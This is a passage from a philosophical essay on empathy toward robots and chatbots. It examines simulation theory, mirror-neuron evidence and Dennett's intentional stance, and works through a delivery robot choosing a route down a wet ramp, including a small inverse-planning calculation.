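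Schmetkamp sees two places where the comparison between robots and fictional characters fails. People can interact with a robot in ways they can't with Anna Karenina. A care robot, for example, can object when a patient refuses to take their medicine. But novels offer detailed inner lives, while robots have no experiences and no life story of their own to tell. She thinks this second gap is smaller than it looks, because a character's experiences exist only in the story.

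A third difference matters more for prediction. If Tolstoy never mentions whether a character is afraid of dogs, readers can fill the gap as they like without being wrong. Whether a delivery robot's planner includes a penalty for falling is a fact about the planner, so an onlooker can guess incorrectly. Novelists also write characters so that human readers can follow them, and engineers rarely design route planners with that aim. Being good at understanding fictional people therefore doesn't guarantee being good at understanding robots, even if both count as empathy.

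Schmetkamp's position also contains a tension. She begins from the objection that robots have no beliefs because they have no consciousness, but ends by saying that a robot acts on its beliefs. These statements are consistent only if some kind of belief doesn't require consciousness.

### Currie's case against empathising with ChatGPT

In *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, Currie (2026) denies that ChatGPT has emotions, values or beliefs of any kind. She argues that people can't empathise with it on any of three standard accounts of empathy. Her examples concern models up to GPT-5.1.

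One premise of the argument from emotion is that we can empathise with an agent only if it has emotions, which we either share or attend to. The other is that ChatGPT has none. Currie supports the second premise by saying that ChatGPT has no states that mark things as good or bad for it, no bodily feelings, and no real grasp of what emotions are. It can put "love" and "care" in the same sentence because the words often occur together, but it does not prefer being loved to being sad.

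The argument from values draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who holds that empathising means understanding what someone values in the way that they value it. Currie imagines Sarah, an environmental activist in California who is deciding whether to leave for a law degree. Empathising with Sarah requires understanding how she values her particular community, by that particular beach, and how she sees leaving as both a loss and a gain. Knowing that she values community and justice, as many people do, isn't enough. Currie adds the premise that ChatGPT values nothing in particular, so there is nothing of this kind to understand.

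The argument from cognitive empathy is that we have to understand someone's beliefs to take up their point of view, and that ChatGPT has no beliefs because it only works out which words are likely to come next and never evaluates a sentence as true or false. Currie considers the reply that ChatGPT reliably names Paris as the capital of France, which looks like a standing belief. She answers with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something takes more than being ready to say it. For example, someone who really believes that women are as intelligent as men isn't surprised when a woman says something clever. According to Currie, ChatGPT is ready to say things but lacks everything else that belief requires.

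All three arguments are valid, or nearly so once tidied up, so their success depends mainly on the claims about what ChatGPT lacks. But the general approach has a weakness. Currie says we can empathise with fictional characters because we can conceive of their goals from what the author has told us. Strictly speaking, a character has no more goals than a chatbot does. If conceivable goals are enough, she needs to show that nobody can conceive of goals for ChatGPT, and people easily can. The company that makes a chatbot even gives it a personality, much as an author does for a character.

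Currie answers that people who find a point of view in ChatGPT are projecting their own. She could give a better answer by building on her remark that ChatGPT has at most a "generalist" point of view, made up of what most people or some group might think. A novel fixes a character's outlook fairly firmly, but the same chatbot will argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in another, so anyone trying to adopt its perspective has to ask which perspective to adopt.

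Her claim about beliefs is the easiest to challenge. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind identify a belief by what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it leads its owner to do. Schmetkamp reasons in roughly this way when she says that robots act on beliefs, and notes that many writers describe a robot's computational states as similar in structure to mental ones. On such a view, whether ChatGPT has beliefs depends on whether a piece of information, once it is in the system, affects the rest of what the system does, even if the system produces its answers by predicting words.

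Currie thinks ChatGPT doesn't believe what it is told. She imagines telling it that a woman called Linda lives on Mars and takes part in a feminist movement there. A person who believed this would form other expectations about Linda and about Martian workplaces, she argues, whereas ChatGPT does not learn as it goes and has a limited memory of the conversation. But within that conversation, the information does affect other answers. If you ask a current chatbot to write Linda a speech or guess what annoys her about her job, Mars and feminism will both shape the answer. The effect ends with the conversation, but that is weak evidence against belief, since a man with severe amnesia can believe for ten minutes that his visitor is a nurse.

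Currie also says that a model that played the board game Othello perfectly would be relying on statistics about moves, without any inner model of the board. That may be true, but researchers study such systems to find out whether they contain a model of the board, so she can't use the answer as a premise. Her claim that ChatGPT can't reason about relations such as "more beautiful than" is out of date, if it was ever right, because current models routinely handle such comparisons.

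The argument about values is more evenly balanced. Currie allows that if ChatGPT could query the world on its own in pursuit of a goal, there would be something it is like for it to have values. Chatbots now search the web and run programs for long stretches to finish a task, so by her own test the premise needs a new defence. But the test is too generous, because a program can pursue a goal without there being anything it is like to be that program. A functionalist might still say that a chatbot has preferences, for instance because it consistently refuses certain requests however users phrase them. Even then, a consistent refusal or a goal that a user typed in a minute ago is very different from Sarah's attachment to her beach.

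Functional arguments exist for emotion too. Hamilton (2014), in *On the Possibility of Robots Having Emotions*, argues that Kismet and Leonardo, two robots that engineers at MIT designed to express emotions, can have emotions although they lack subjective feelings. If Hamilton is right, Currie can't infer that ChatGPT has no emotions from the claim that it feels nothing. But this does little to support affective empathy with machines, because the empathiser is supposed to share the felt part of an emotion, and a machine that feels nothing has no feeling to share. Currie's argument from emotion therefore holds up best of the three, provided that empathy needs a real feeling to match, a requirement Misselhorn gave up.

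### Empathy as something between two parties

Some of these philosophers are arguing about different things. Malinowska sorts researchers' uses of "empathy" for robots into substantive, functional and relational ones. Roughly, a substantive use depends on each party's actual inner states, which is how Redstone and Currie understand the word. A functional use depends on what those states do, as in Hamilton's treatment of emotion. A relational use depends on what happens between the two parties.

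Malinowska prefers the relational approach of *Emotions in Relation* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2020), which proposes replacing the question "Can robots have emotions?" with "Can robots affectively coordinate with humans?" On this approach, emotions and empathy result from two parties adjusting to each other's expressions. For example, a robot droops, its owner softens her voice, and the robot perks up. According to *What Does It Mean to Empathise with a Robot?*, Adam Mickiewicz University's summary of her article, Malinowska considers the word "empathy" useful in research on robots, even though people often use it there in a naive, everyday sense.

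This approach avoids the puzzle by dropping the premise that empathy must correspond to a state inside the other party. It also changes which cases count as empathy. Someone across the street who winces when a robot falls has not coordinated with it, so it is unclear whether she empathises. An owner whose robot toy droops and perks up on a timer might seem to coordinate with it very well. Researchers could study such exchanges as empathy, but a smooth exchange shows only that the robot's displays suit its owner, not that they indicate the robot's condition or what it will do next.

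Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Why Care About Robots?*, takes a relational view of how we should treat robots. Philosophers usually decide how to treat a thing by its properties. For example, they might argue that conscious beings have rights and robots aren't conscious, so robots have no rights. Coeckelbergh distrusts both premises, because people have been confidently wrong about which beings have moral standing, as the history of slavery shows, and nobody can directly check what another creature experiences. He also thinks this approach is too detached, since in practice people's sense of a robot's moral standing grows out of how they encounter it and talk about it.

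One of Coeckelbergh's examples is *La Cour des Miracles*, an installation by Bill Vorn and Louis-Philippe Demers in which metal machines groan and seem to be in pain. Visitors may respond to the apparent suffering even though they know what the machines are. Coeckelbergh recommends being less certain, and possibly responding first, in case some suffering is real, but he does not conclude that the machines suffer.

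Coeckelbergh's account of how people come to care about robots fits the experiments in which a short story made people slower to hit a robot with a hammer. But he also says that there is "no such thing as a robot-in-itself", independent of the people who deal with it. Whatever that means for morality, it can't be true of the things that determine what a robot does. Calling a delivery robot "poor thing" may change how passers-by treat it, but it doesn't change the friction of its wheels.

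Another of his examples shows the difference. Boston Dynamics released a video of its staff kicking Spot, a robot dog, to show that Spot could regain its balance after a kick. Viewers responded with comments such as "Poor Spot!" The video made people pity the robot, even though it was evidence that Spot is hard to knock over.

### What the strategic argument needs

Schmetkamp describes a strategic argument for empathising with robots, which is that it helps people predict them. She includes what a robot "might even 'feel'" among the things worth understanding. She doesn't rest her own case on this argument, since she thinks people should treat robots as companions and not only as tools. But this is the argument that connects empathy with prediction, and it requires much less than the word "empathy" suggests.

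To predict the route of the delivery robot at the top of the wet ramp, the onlooker needs to know what its sensors register, its destination, and how its planner weighs a longer route against a possible fall. If she works these out by considering the situation from the robot's position, she is using cognitive empathy in a modest sense. None of these is a feeling, and she can get them all right while staying calm. A lurch in her stomach would not help her predict the route, because she would feel the same lurch whether or not the planner took falls into account.

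Mentioning what robots might feel therefore does not support the strategic argument as long as they feel nothing. If engineers gave a robot an internal state that worked like fear and made it back away from edges, it would help the onlooker to know that the state was there and what it did, but she would not have to be afraid herself. A feeling could still help indirectly, for instance by making her look more closely at the wheels, but her prediction would improve because of the closer look.

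Misselhorn, Redstone and Malinowska can all accept this argument despite their disagreement about the word "empathy", because it doesn't depend on whether a wince counts. Currie denies that ChatGPT has any point of view to take up, but the argument only requires that a machine has some information and lacks other information, and that this affects what it does. Suppose a tenant pastes the first two pages of her lease into a chatbot and asks whether she may keep a dog, when the rule about pets is on page four. If she considers which pages the chatbot has, she can predict that its answer won't be based on that rule, though it may guess what the rule says. She doesn't have to decide whether it has beliefs, and feeling sorry for it wouldn't improve her prediction.

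## How could simulating a machine predict what it will do?

An onlooker could try to predict the delivery robot's route by imagining herself in its position, with a wet ramp, a longer dry route and a door to reach, and seeing what she would choose. People do this with one another all the time, and simulation theory treats it as central to how they understand each other. The philosophers who developed the theory had other people in mind. Finding where the method relies on the two parties being alike helps show whether it also works for a machine.

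### Using one's own mind as a model

Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern simulation theory in two articles in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became its best-known defender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a man called Frank, who is standing outside a café. He wants a beer and believes the café sells it, so he decides to go in. Someone at home can predict this by pretending to have Frank's desire and belief and letting her own decision-making work on them. This produces a pretend decision to enter the café, which she attributes to Frank. She doesn't get up herself because her decision-making is running "off-line", disconnected from action. She can make the prediction without knowing how decision-making works, because she uses her own.

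Theory theory holds instead that people predict behaviour by applying general knowledge about how minds work, usually without being able to state it. For example, they might know that someone who wants something, and believes an action will get it, will normally take that action. Some theory theorists think children work out this knowledge from evidence, much as scientists do, while others think a large part of it is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compare the two theories to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather. Theory theory is like calculating the answer from aerodynamics, and simulation is like testing a model aeroplane, with the predictor's own mind as the model. Most researchers now think people use both methods, though nobody knows in what proportion.

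The predictor's choice of method hardly matters for Frank, since both methods give the same answer, but it may matter a good deal for a robot. A theory of the robot fails if its rules don't hold for the robot. Simulation uses a human being as the model, so it fails if the human differs from the robot in a way that affects the result.

Under the encyclopedia's working definition, one mental state simulates another only if the two resemble each other and come from the same type of mechanism, which does its normal job in one case and is used for imagining in the other. A route planner isn't a human decision-making mechanism, so people can't simulate a delivery robot's choice of route. An onlooker who tries is simulating a person in the robot's place.

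Heal thinks a definition of simulation shouldn't mention mechanisms. Suppose the mind had one decision-making mechanism for real beliefs and another for imagined ones, and both followed the same logical principles. She thinks the second could still simulate the first. If so, whether we can simulate the robot depends on whether its planner gets from information to choice by steps like those of human reasoning, and its running on silicon doesn't matter in itself. This seems the better standard for prediction, since a model that goes through the same steps gives the same answer whatever it is made of.

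Gordon and Goldman disagree about what happens after the predictor imagines being in the other person's position. According to Goldman, she introspects, recognises the state she has produced as a decision or a fear, and attributes a state of that kind to the other person. In Gordon's account, she doesn't introspect. To find out whether Tom believes that his dog enjoys television, she imagines being Tom and asks whether the dog enjoys television. Gordon's version looks safer for machines, because an onlooker who introspects and finds dread may attribute dread to a robot that has nothing like it. If she instead asks "Is the ramp slippery?" from the robot's position, she is at least thinking about the ramp.

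### Simulating the robot at the ramp

The onlooker supposes that the robot's goal is to reach the door, that it has both routes on its map and that it has detected the water. She imagines being in that position, with small hard wheels and carrying someone's dinner, and finds that she would take the longer, dry route, so she predicts that the robot will too. She will often be right, but this method can fail in several ways.

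First, she may be wrong about what information the robot has. She can see the water gleaming from where she stands, but the robot's low camera may miss it. People make this mistake with each other too. Psychologists call it the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what we know. She may also overlook information that only the robot has, such as a message that another robot fell on the ramp an hour ago.

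Even if an onlooker has the right information, the planner may weigh it differently than she would. Suppose the planner scores each route by adding its length to 500 metres multiplied by its estimate of the chance of a fall, then picks the route with the lower score. The ramp is 6 metres long and the covered route is 40. If the planner puts the chance of a fall at 5 per cent on the ramp and zero on the covered route, the ramp scores 6 + 25 = 31 against 40, so the robot takes the ramp. At 10 per cent, the ramp scores 56 and the robot takes the covered route, with the switch at 6.8 per cent. An onlooker who would never risk a 5 per cent chance of a fall to save 34 metres will wrongly predict the covered route in the first case. Imagining the scene more vividly won't help her, because nothing in her own decision-making corresponds to the 500-metre figure. She may also consider options that the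 planner doesn't have, such as edging down sideways while holding the rail.

An onlooker's own fears can also affect her prediction. To simulate someone else, a person has to set aside her own preferences and feelings, which is hard, and simulation theorists expect people to fail at it often. They count the frequency of these egocentric errors as evidence for their theory. An onlooker who broke her wrist on wet steps last winter may know that the robot has a padded casing and that its operator treats a fall as a minor nuisance, but when she imagines tipping forward, her fear of falling may still influence her pretend decision. The error is predictable, since she will expect the robot to be more cautious than it is. If she also feels alarmed on the robot's behalf, her affective empathy could make the error worse.

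### Does the brain mirror robots?

So far the onlooker has used what Goldman calls high-level simulation, which is usually conscious and deliberate, and which he attributes to the imagination. He thinks there is also low-level simulation, which is automatic, mostly unconscious and triggered by perception. The main candidate is mirroring. In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma found neurons in macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it watched an experimenter do so. Brain scans suggest that humans have something similar for actions, disgust, pain and touch. In one experiment, the same small brain region became active when people smelled something foul and when they watched the faces of disgusted people. If watching a robot triggered a process like this, the onlooker might get a prediction without imagining anything.

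In *The anthropomorphic brain*, Gazzola, Rizzolatti and colleagues (2007) compared how people's brains respond to the actions of a person and of an industrial robot. As Turella (2009) describes it in *Visual features of an observed agent*, participants watched the person or the robot perform actions on one day and performed the actions themselves on another. Seeing the robotic hand and seeing the human hand activated the mirror system to a similar degree. Gazzola and colleagues suggested that the system responds to the goal of an action, such as reaching for an object, rather than to how the hand moves. They also thought the system might partly explain why people who watch *Star Wars* can't help attributing feelings to R2-D2.

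Oberman, McCleery and colleagues (2007), in *EEG evidence for mirror neuron activity*, measured the mu rhythm, a brain wave recorded over the areas that control movement. It weakens when people move and when they watch somebody else move. It also weakened in 17 students when they watched a robot hand pick up a ball or grasp at nothing. The researchers found no significant difference between these students and 20 others who had watched a human hand open and close (p > 0.27).

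This evidence is weaker than it sounds. An experimenter off camera operated the robot hand, and the team took care to give it the timing and path of a typical human grasp. The students were in effect watching a person's movement made by a mechanical hand. A non-significant difference between two small groups also doesn't show that the groups responded equally.

In the same paper, viewers' mu rhythm did not differ significantly between films of a person deliberately opening and closing their hand and films in which a string pulled the hand open and closed. An onlooker can't learn much about what the person intends from a signal that doesn't distinguish these cases. Oberman and colleagues nonetheless propose using such signals as a neural "Turing test" of whether people see a robot in human terms.

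Press (2011), in *Action observation and robotic agents*, reviewed this research and called such inferences premature, though not necessarily wrong. Most studies find that people respond differently to watching humans and machines. For example, people moving an arm up and down begin to stray sideways if they watch another person's arm moving from side to side, but not if they watch a robot arm do the same. The shape of what they watch and the way it moves both affect the response, but being told whether it is a human or a robot mostly doesn't. Press suspects that Gazzola and colleagues' goal-based explanation can't be right for the system as a whole, because so many other experiments found that the manner of a movement matters.

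Press attributes the human advantage to learning. Throughout our lives, we have watched human hands, including our own, while making the same movements. If that is the reason, practice with a robot should remove the difference, and in one experiment by Press's group it did. Before training, participants automatically imitated a human hand more than a robotic one. After they had practised opening and closing their own hands to match the robotic hand, they imitated both equally. In another experiment, people learned dance steps from a sequence of arrows, sometimes accompanied by a video of a dancer. Afterwards, the sequences they had practised produced more activity in part of the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, whether or not the dancer was shown. Participants presumably didn't attribute a mind to the arrows, so this sort of activity is poor evidence that people are attributing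 a mind to anything.

In *The thing that should not be*, Saygin, Chaminade and colleagues (2012) scanned people's brains while they watched films of a human, a mechanical-looking robot and an android that looked human but moved mechanically. The android was modelled on the human in the films, according to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a review of such research. The android produced the most distinctive brain response. Saygin and colleagues interpreted this as prediction error, meaning that the brain expected something that looked human to move like a human and responded to the mismatch. If they are right, the android's appearance led viewers' brains to use the wrong model, though the experiment didn't test whether viewers could predict what the android would do next.

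People can use experience of their own bodies to judge a machine's actions if engineers make it move as a human would. The review *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way* describes an experiment in which people watched either a person or a humanoid robot called iCub handle an object weighing between 100 and 400 grams, and judged the object's weight. They were as accurate with the robot as with the person. The experimenters had programmed iCub's movements to vary with the weight as a human's would. A robot that lifted everything at the same speed would not give viewers this clue, and neither would the delivery robot, which doesn't lift anything.

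Critics of mirror neurons doubt that mirroring explains even how we understand human actions. The evidence shows mainly that mirroring and understanding occur together. According to the encyclopedia, no study has examined whether disrupting the mirror circuit in monkeys impairs their understanding of actions, and evidence from people with brain damage is inconclusive. Gergely Csibra and Pierre Jacob suggest that understanding comes first. On Jacob's account, we already have an idea of what someone intends, and the brain uses mirroring to work out their next movement. If he is right, mirroring would be of little use at the ramp, because the onlooker doesn't know the robot's intended route.

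Goldman and other defenders of mirroring think the case for it is strongest for emotions. People with Huntington's disease, which can damage parts of the brain involved in disgust, have trouble both feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even though they still know what it is. But they can recognise disgust from other things they see, so mirroring isn't the only way to recognise it. Mirroring would help someone observing a robot only if the robot's facial expression were a reliable sign of something inside it.

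"Simulation" therefore covers at least two quite different processes. Partly for this reason, *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation* criticises the term for picking out no theoretically interesting category. Because the processes differ, a brain response to a robot's grasp is not evidence that imagining oneself as a robot gives correct predictions.

### Minds unlike our own

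The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks our reliance on simulation to predict people is a reason to distrust it for other kinds of mind. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that a human brain is far too complicated to predict by working out how its parts interact. We can predict one another only because we have brains of the same design and can make our own imitate someone else's. He calls this "empathic inference". For example, you can predict what an angry person will do without being angry yourself, because your brain can produce a faint version of their anger. Yudkowsky thinks this works because members of a sexually reproducing species have to share the same complex machinery, and because our ancestors never had to model any other kind of mind in detail.

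Simulation stops working, he argues, for a mind that has different emotions or none. Someone asked to imagine an alien from a universe with four spatial dimensions can't rearrange their visual cortex to see as it would. His example of something powerful that works nothing like a person is natural selection, which builds complicated organisms without emotions. Biologists have had to work hard since the 1960s to stop treating it as if it thought like a human.

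The first half of this argument is a very strong version of simulation theory, and a theory theorist would reject it. We can predict what people will do from what they want and believe without understanding their neurons, just as we can predict that a dropped cup will fall without knowing atomic physics. If I know that a boy is happy whenever he finds a dollar and that he has just found one, I can work out that he is happy without imagining anything.

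Yudkowsky's reasoning also has an encouraging side for anyone watching a delivery robot. Empathy is indispensable between people, on his account, because brains are too complicated to work out in any other way. A planner that adds a penalty to a distance isn't. The onlooker can learn how it works and do the sum. His objection is much more serious for a machine that is about as complicated as a brain but works differently, because then neither imagination nor theory is easy to apply. (Large language models might be an intermediate case, since they learn from human writing.)

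An onlooker who identifies a machine's goals correctly may still mispredict it, because what a goal leads an agent to do depends on the rest of its mind. When a neighbour says she is going to the shop, we assume she will turn back if she smells smoke from her kitchen and won't climb in through a window if the shop is shut. We supply these assumptions from our own minds without noticing. A robot's "goal" of reaching a door may be just a pair of coordinates, without any such concerns about safety or other people's property.

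If the building's owners replaced the ramp with a lift, for example, knowing the robot's habits would be little help in predicting what it would do. We could still guess the neighbour's behaviour fairly easily by imagining using the lift ourselves, because she would probably do much the same.

Some constraints apply to almost any agent, however it works inside. Anything that has to get to the door must use a route that leads there, and two robots on a narrow ramp have to avoid colliding. An onlooker can rely on her own reasoning about these constraints, but it is easy to overestimate how many there are. Most people would realise that a robot may not be afraid of falling, but fewer would question the assumption that it plans the whole journey before it sets off, which may also be just how a person would do it.

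Yudkowsky thinks a mind can be predicted without empathy. In *Sympathetic Minds*, another essay on Read the Sequences, he points out that an AI could model a person as it would anything else, without putting itself into a similar state. But to show readers how a mind without sympathy would see them, he asks them to imagine being a useful machine, something like a saw, with levers that make it produce coins or fire a bullet. This exercise also relies on imagination, though he corrects it heavily. He seems to think that people can learn something about an alien mind this way if they get the right instructions.

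### When correction turns into theory

Simulation theorists have always allowed for such corrections. Gordon distinguishes imagining oneself in another person's situation from imagining *being* that person, as an actor becomes a character. To predict how an acquaintance will vote, we might recall what he has said, or even how he dresses and what he eats, and imagine voting as someone like him. Similarly, the onlooker can crouch to the height of the robot's camera and set aside her hurry and her dislike of getting wet. Some Mars rover operators go further and imagine having the rover's body and senses, which researchers call technomorphism.

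However, each correction draws on knowledge about the robot, and at some point the prediction may come entirely from that knowledge. Daniel Dennett raised this problem in 1987. He wrote that if he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, whatever comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics, and he asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that bridges are nothing like us but other people are, so with people we can let our own minds run and see what happens. Frank Jackson answered that this assumes people are psychologically alike, which is itself a piece of theory. Defenders of simulation have a good reply, which is that people have to be alike for simulation to work, but nobody has to know that they are.

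One person can simulate another without a theory of how they are alike, because two people are alike whether or not either of them has thought about it. But an onlooker resembles a robot's route planner only in some respects, and unless she knows which ones, she can't tell when to trust what she imagines. She therefore needs at least some theory of the machine to simulate it reliably.

One test of how much simulation remains is whether a calculator could have made her prediction from the same facts, without her own perception or judgement. When she crouches down and finds that the water is hard to see from there, she is using her own eyes in place of the camera. When she sets aside her hurry, she still uses her own judgement to weigh what is left. But once she multiplies 500 metres by the chance of a fall instead of relying on her sense of how bad a fall would be, and picks the lower total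 instead of choosing for herself, a calculator would give the same answer. She may still picture herself as a box on wheels, but this no longer affects her prediction. Her method therefore gradually turns from simulation into theory as she corrects the decision process, but not when she corrects only the inputs.

Correcting the inputs to the simulation answers Yudkowsky only where the machine reasons roughly as we do and differs just in its information or goals. Where its reasoning is different, the correction that would make the prediction right would also make empathy unnecessary.

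Another limit, according to Heal, is that simulation applies only where one thought gives a person a reason for another, as when someone who wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant delivers it decides to call the restaurant. We can't work out by imagination how a drug will alter someone's mood, because the drug isn't a reason for anything. A robot's choice between two routes, given a map and a penalty for falling, is at least similar to reasoning, but no reasoning determines whether its tyres grip or its battery fades in the cold. So even if the onlooker correctly predicts that the robot will take the ramp, she will need to know something about tyres and wet metal to predict whether it gets to the bottom upright.

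Imagining the robot's position can still be useful before any calculation, because it brings up considerations that a rule leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about the boy who is happy whenever he finds a dollar. If we put ourselves in his situation, we quickly think of cases in which the rule would fail. An onlooker who crouches beside the robot might notice that a parked bicycle hides the top of the ramp from its camera. This hypothesis might never have occurred to her while reading about the planner, and she could check it against the robot's logs.

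### Interaction instead of inference

According to both simulation theory and theory theory, we understand others by working out the hidden states that cause their behaviour. Jung (2026) argues in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* that this poorly describes most social life. Suppose someone walking towards you in a corridor raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, you infer that they intend to greet you and then decide to wave back. Jung thinks the gesture is only potentially a greeting, and that your response helps to settle what it was.

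Jung draws on sociologists who study in close detail how conversations and encounters unfold, and rejects three common assumptions in robotics: that the meaning of visible behaviour comes from a hidden state, that making sense of others always requires inference, and that someone who only watches a situation has access to everything needed to understand it. Jung is mainly concerned with how robots should deal with people, but the argument also applies to how people understand robots. If a robot's movements have no fixed meaning, engineers can't make it understandable just by designing clearer movements. People will also need chances to respond to it and see how it responds to them.

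Jung credits theory of mind with major advances in robotics, but claims that research will plateau if it treats inferring hidden states as the foundation of all social interaction. This seems reasonable for encounters in which two parties adjust to each other. If the onlooker meets the robot halfway down the ramp, she can move a little to the left, see what it does and carry on from there, without any view about its planner.

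Jung's view is less convincing as an account of prediction. What a wave means may depend partly on the response, but an onlooker's interpretation of a robot's pause doesn't change which route has the lower total in the robot's planner. One of Jung's own examples also fits the view poorly. Jung presents a 2016 project by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, on self-driving cars that take account of how human drivers will react to them, as modelling social dynamics instead of internal states. But the cars predicted those reactions with a model in which a driver acts to maximise a reward function, which the researchers had estimated from examples of people's driving. A reward function isn't a feeling, but it is a hidden quantity that is supposed to explain what the driver does, much like a goal.

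For the onlooker, the most useful idea in Jung's proposal is that an action can be a probe, done partly to find out how the other party will respond. On a dry day, when the robot normally goes straight down the ramp, she could pour a bottle of water over it and watch. If the robot turned round and took the covered route, she would have much better evidence about wet days than she could get by imagining. But she would think of using water only if she already suspected that the planner took slipperiness into account, which is itself a guess about a hidden state.

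## Does prediction require that the machine has experiences?

An onlooker who wonders whether the delivery robot takes slipperiness into account is guessing at a hidden state, which need not be a feeling. In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described how people predict machines from the machines' goals and information. If this method works, an observer may never need to know whether a machine has experiences, that is, whether there is something it is like to be that machine.

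### Three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes three stances that people can take towards a system they want to predict. Consider a thermostat with its dial at 20 degrees. Someone taking the *physical stance* relies on the laws of nature and the physical condition of the device. As the room cools, a metal strip inside it bends until it closes a circuit. Someone taking the *design stance* ignores the strip, assumes that the thermostat works as its makers intended, and predicts that the boiler will come on when the room drops below 20 degrees. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thermostat as a rational agent that wants the room to be at 20 degrees, believes the room is colder than that, and will therefore turn on the boiler.

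All three give the same prediction, and the intentional stance seems a roundabout way to reach it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests why in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. Talk of beliefs and desires is useful when it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and "it wants food" connects them. A thermostat is different because one mechanical explanation, of its switch, covers everything it does.

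Dennett's main example was a chess-playing computer. Its opponent could in principle trace every current through the circuits or follow the program line by line, but the best programs of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. The opponent can still ask which move would be best, given the aim of checkmate, the rules and the position on the board. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) points out that a typical position allows very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones. The intentional stance therefore narrows the options even when it can't single out one move.

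The intentional stance, which treats a machine as a rational agent, fails when the machine does something irrational. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, retell an account of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, in which the computer made a bizarre rook move and soon lost the game. Kasparov looked for a purpose behind the move, and later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose moves for the machine. The move was actually a bug. The program had failed to choose a move, so it picked one at random.

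Anyone using the intentional stance also has to decide what the system wants. Dennett advises beginning with the desires it *ought* to have, and his list of basic desires starts with survival and the absence of pain. This works well for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, because natural selection has favoured mice that avoid cats. A delivery robot has no such history, so an onlooker can't assume that it wants to survive.

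Dennett also has to rule out correct predictions that don't depend on the attributed beliefs. Someone could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and made up the beliefs to fit. Likewise, once an onlooker had seen the robot take either route, she could make up beliefs to explain that route.

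Predicting a machine's behaviour this way doesn't require a view about whether it is conscious. According to Dennett, we treat chess computers as having goals and information whatever we think of their inner lives, and the calculation is the same whether we call the information "beliefs" or something more cautious. In *True Believers*, he makes the bolder claim that any system this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance really is a believer. But that claim is about belief rather than consciousness, and people can use the strategy without accepting it.

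### The argument in steps

Dennett's remarks suggest a general argument about prediction and experience:

1. To predict what a machine will do, an observer needs to know about states of the machine that covary with its behaviour, meaning that what it tends to do differs when the state differs.
2. The observer can specify such a state by what causes it and what it causes.
3. This specification leaves open whether the machine feels anything when it is in that state.
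4. So the observer can predict the machine's behaviour whether or not it has experiences, and a successful prediction doesn't prove that it has any.

In the delivery robot, the relevant state might be a high estimate of the chance of a fall. Water in front of the camera causes this estimate, which makes the planner less likely to choose the ramp. An observer who knows this can predict the robot's route on a wet day without deciding whether the estimate feels like anything to the robot.

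A functionalist about pain might object to step 3, because functionalism implies that a full description of a state's causes and effects would settle whether it is pain. But an observer needs far less than a full description to predict a route. Pain interrupts a person's thoughts, makes her rub the sore place and discourages her from doing the same thing again, among many other effects, while the robot's estimate may affect only one sum. Few functionalists would call such an estimate pain. The objection would be stronger for a machine whose internal states had most of the effects that pain has in us. An observer who described those states in enough detail to predict everything the machine did might have described a feeling without realising it.

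### The ramp in numbers

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the intentional stance into a mathematical model. They assume that an agent usually chooses the action with the highest expected value but sometimes chooses a worse one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), so for any set of options:

P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

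The number β measures how consistently the agent picks the best option. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks the best option.

Suppose the ramp takes the delivery robot 2 minutes, with a 0.2 chance of damage, and the dry route takes 5 minutes and is safe. Damage counts as 30 extra minutes, and β is 1. The value of each route is minus its expected total time, including the extra minutes for damage.

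| | Cost of the ramp | Cost of the dry route | Probability of the dry route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot weighs damage | 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 | 5 | exp(−5) ÷ (exp(−5) + exp(−8)) ≈ 0.95 |
| The robot ignores damage | 2 | 5 | exp(−5) ÷ (exp(−5) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.05 |

The two robots may be equally fragile, and they face the same ramp. The observer's prediction depends almost entirely on whether the controller avoids damage. The formula has no term for whether damage hurts, so the probability would still be 0.95 if the 30 represented a repair bill, an angry customer or agony.

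Knowing that falls hurt the robot could still help the onlooker estimate the penalty it assigns to them. We expect people to avoid things that hurt them, so if she somehow learned that the robot suffered when it fell, she could reasonably guess that the penalty was large. But she can also learn the penalty from the robot's code or its past choices, and once she knows it, learning about the pain wouldn't change her prediction.

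The model also works in reverse, which is why Baker and colleagues call it *inverse* planning. An observer who sees what an agent does can use Bayes' rule to infer what it was probably trying to do. If she initially thinks the robot is equally likely to weigh damage or ignore it, seeing it take the dry route once on a wet day should raise her probability that it weighs damage from 50 to 95 per cent. A second such trip would raise it above 99 per cent.

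She learns almost nothing by watching the robot on dry days. If the ramp dries out and the chance of damage drops to 0.01, even a robot that weighs damage will count the ramp as 2.3 minutes on average. It will then take the longer route only about 6 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for a robot that ignores damage. She also learns little if the robot is erratic, because with β at 0.1, one wet-day trip by the dry route would raise her probability that it weighs damage only from 50 to 57 per cent.

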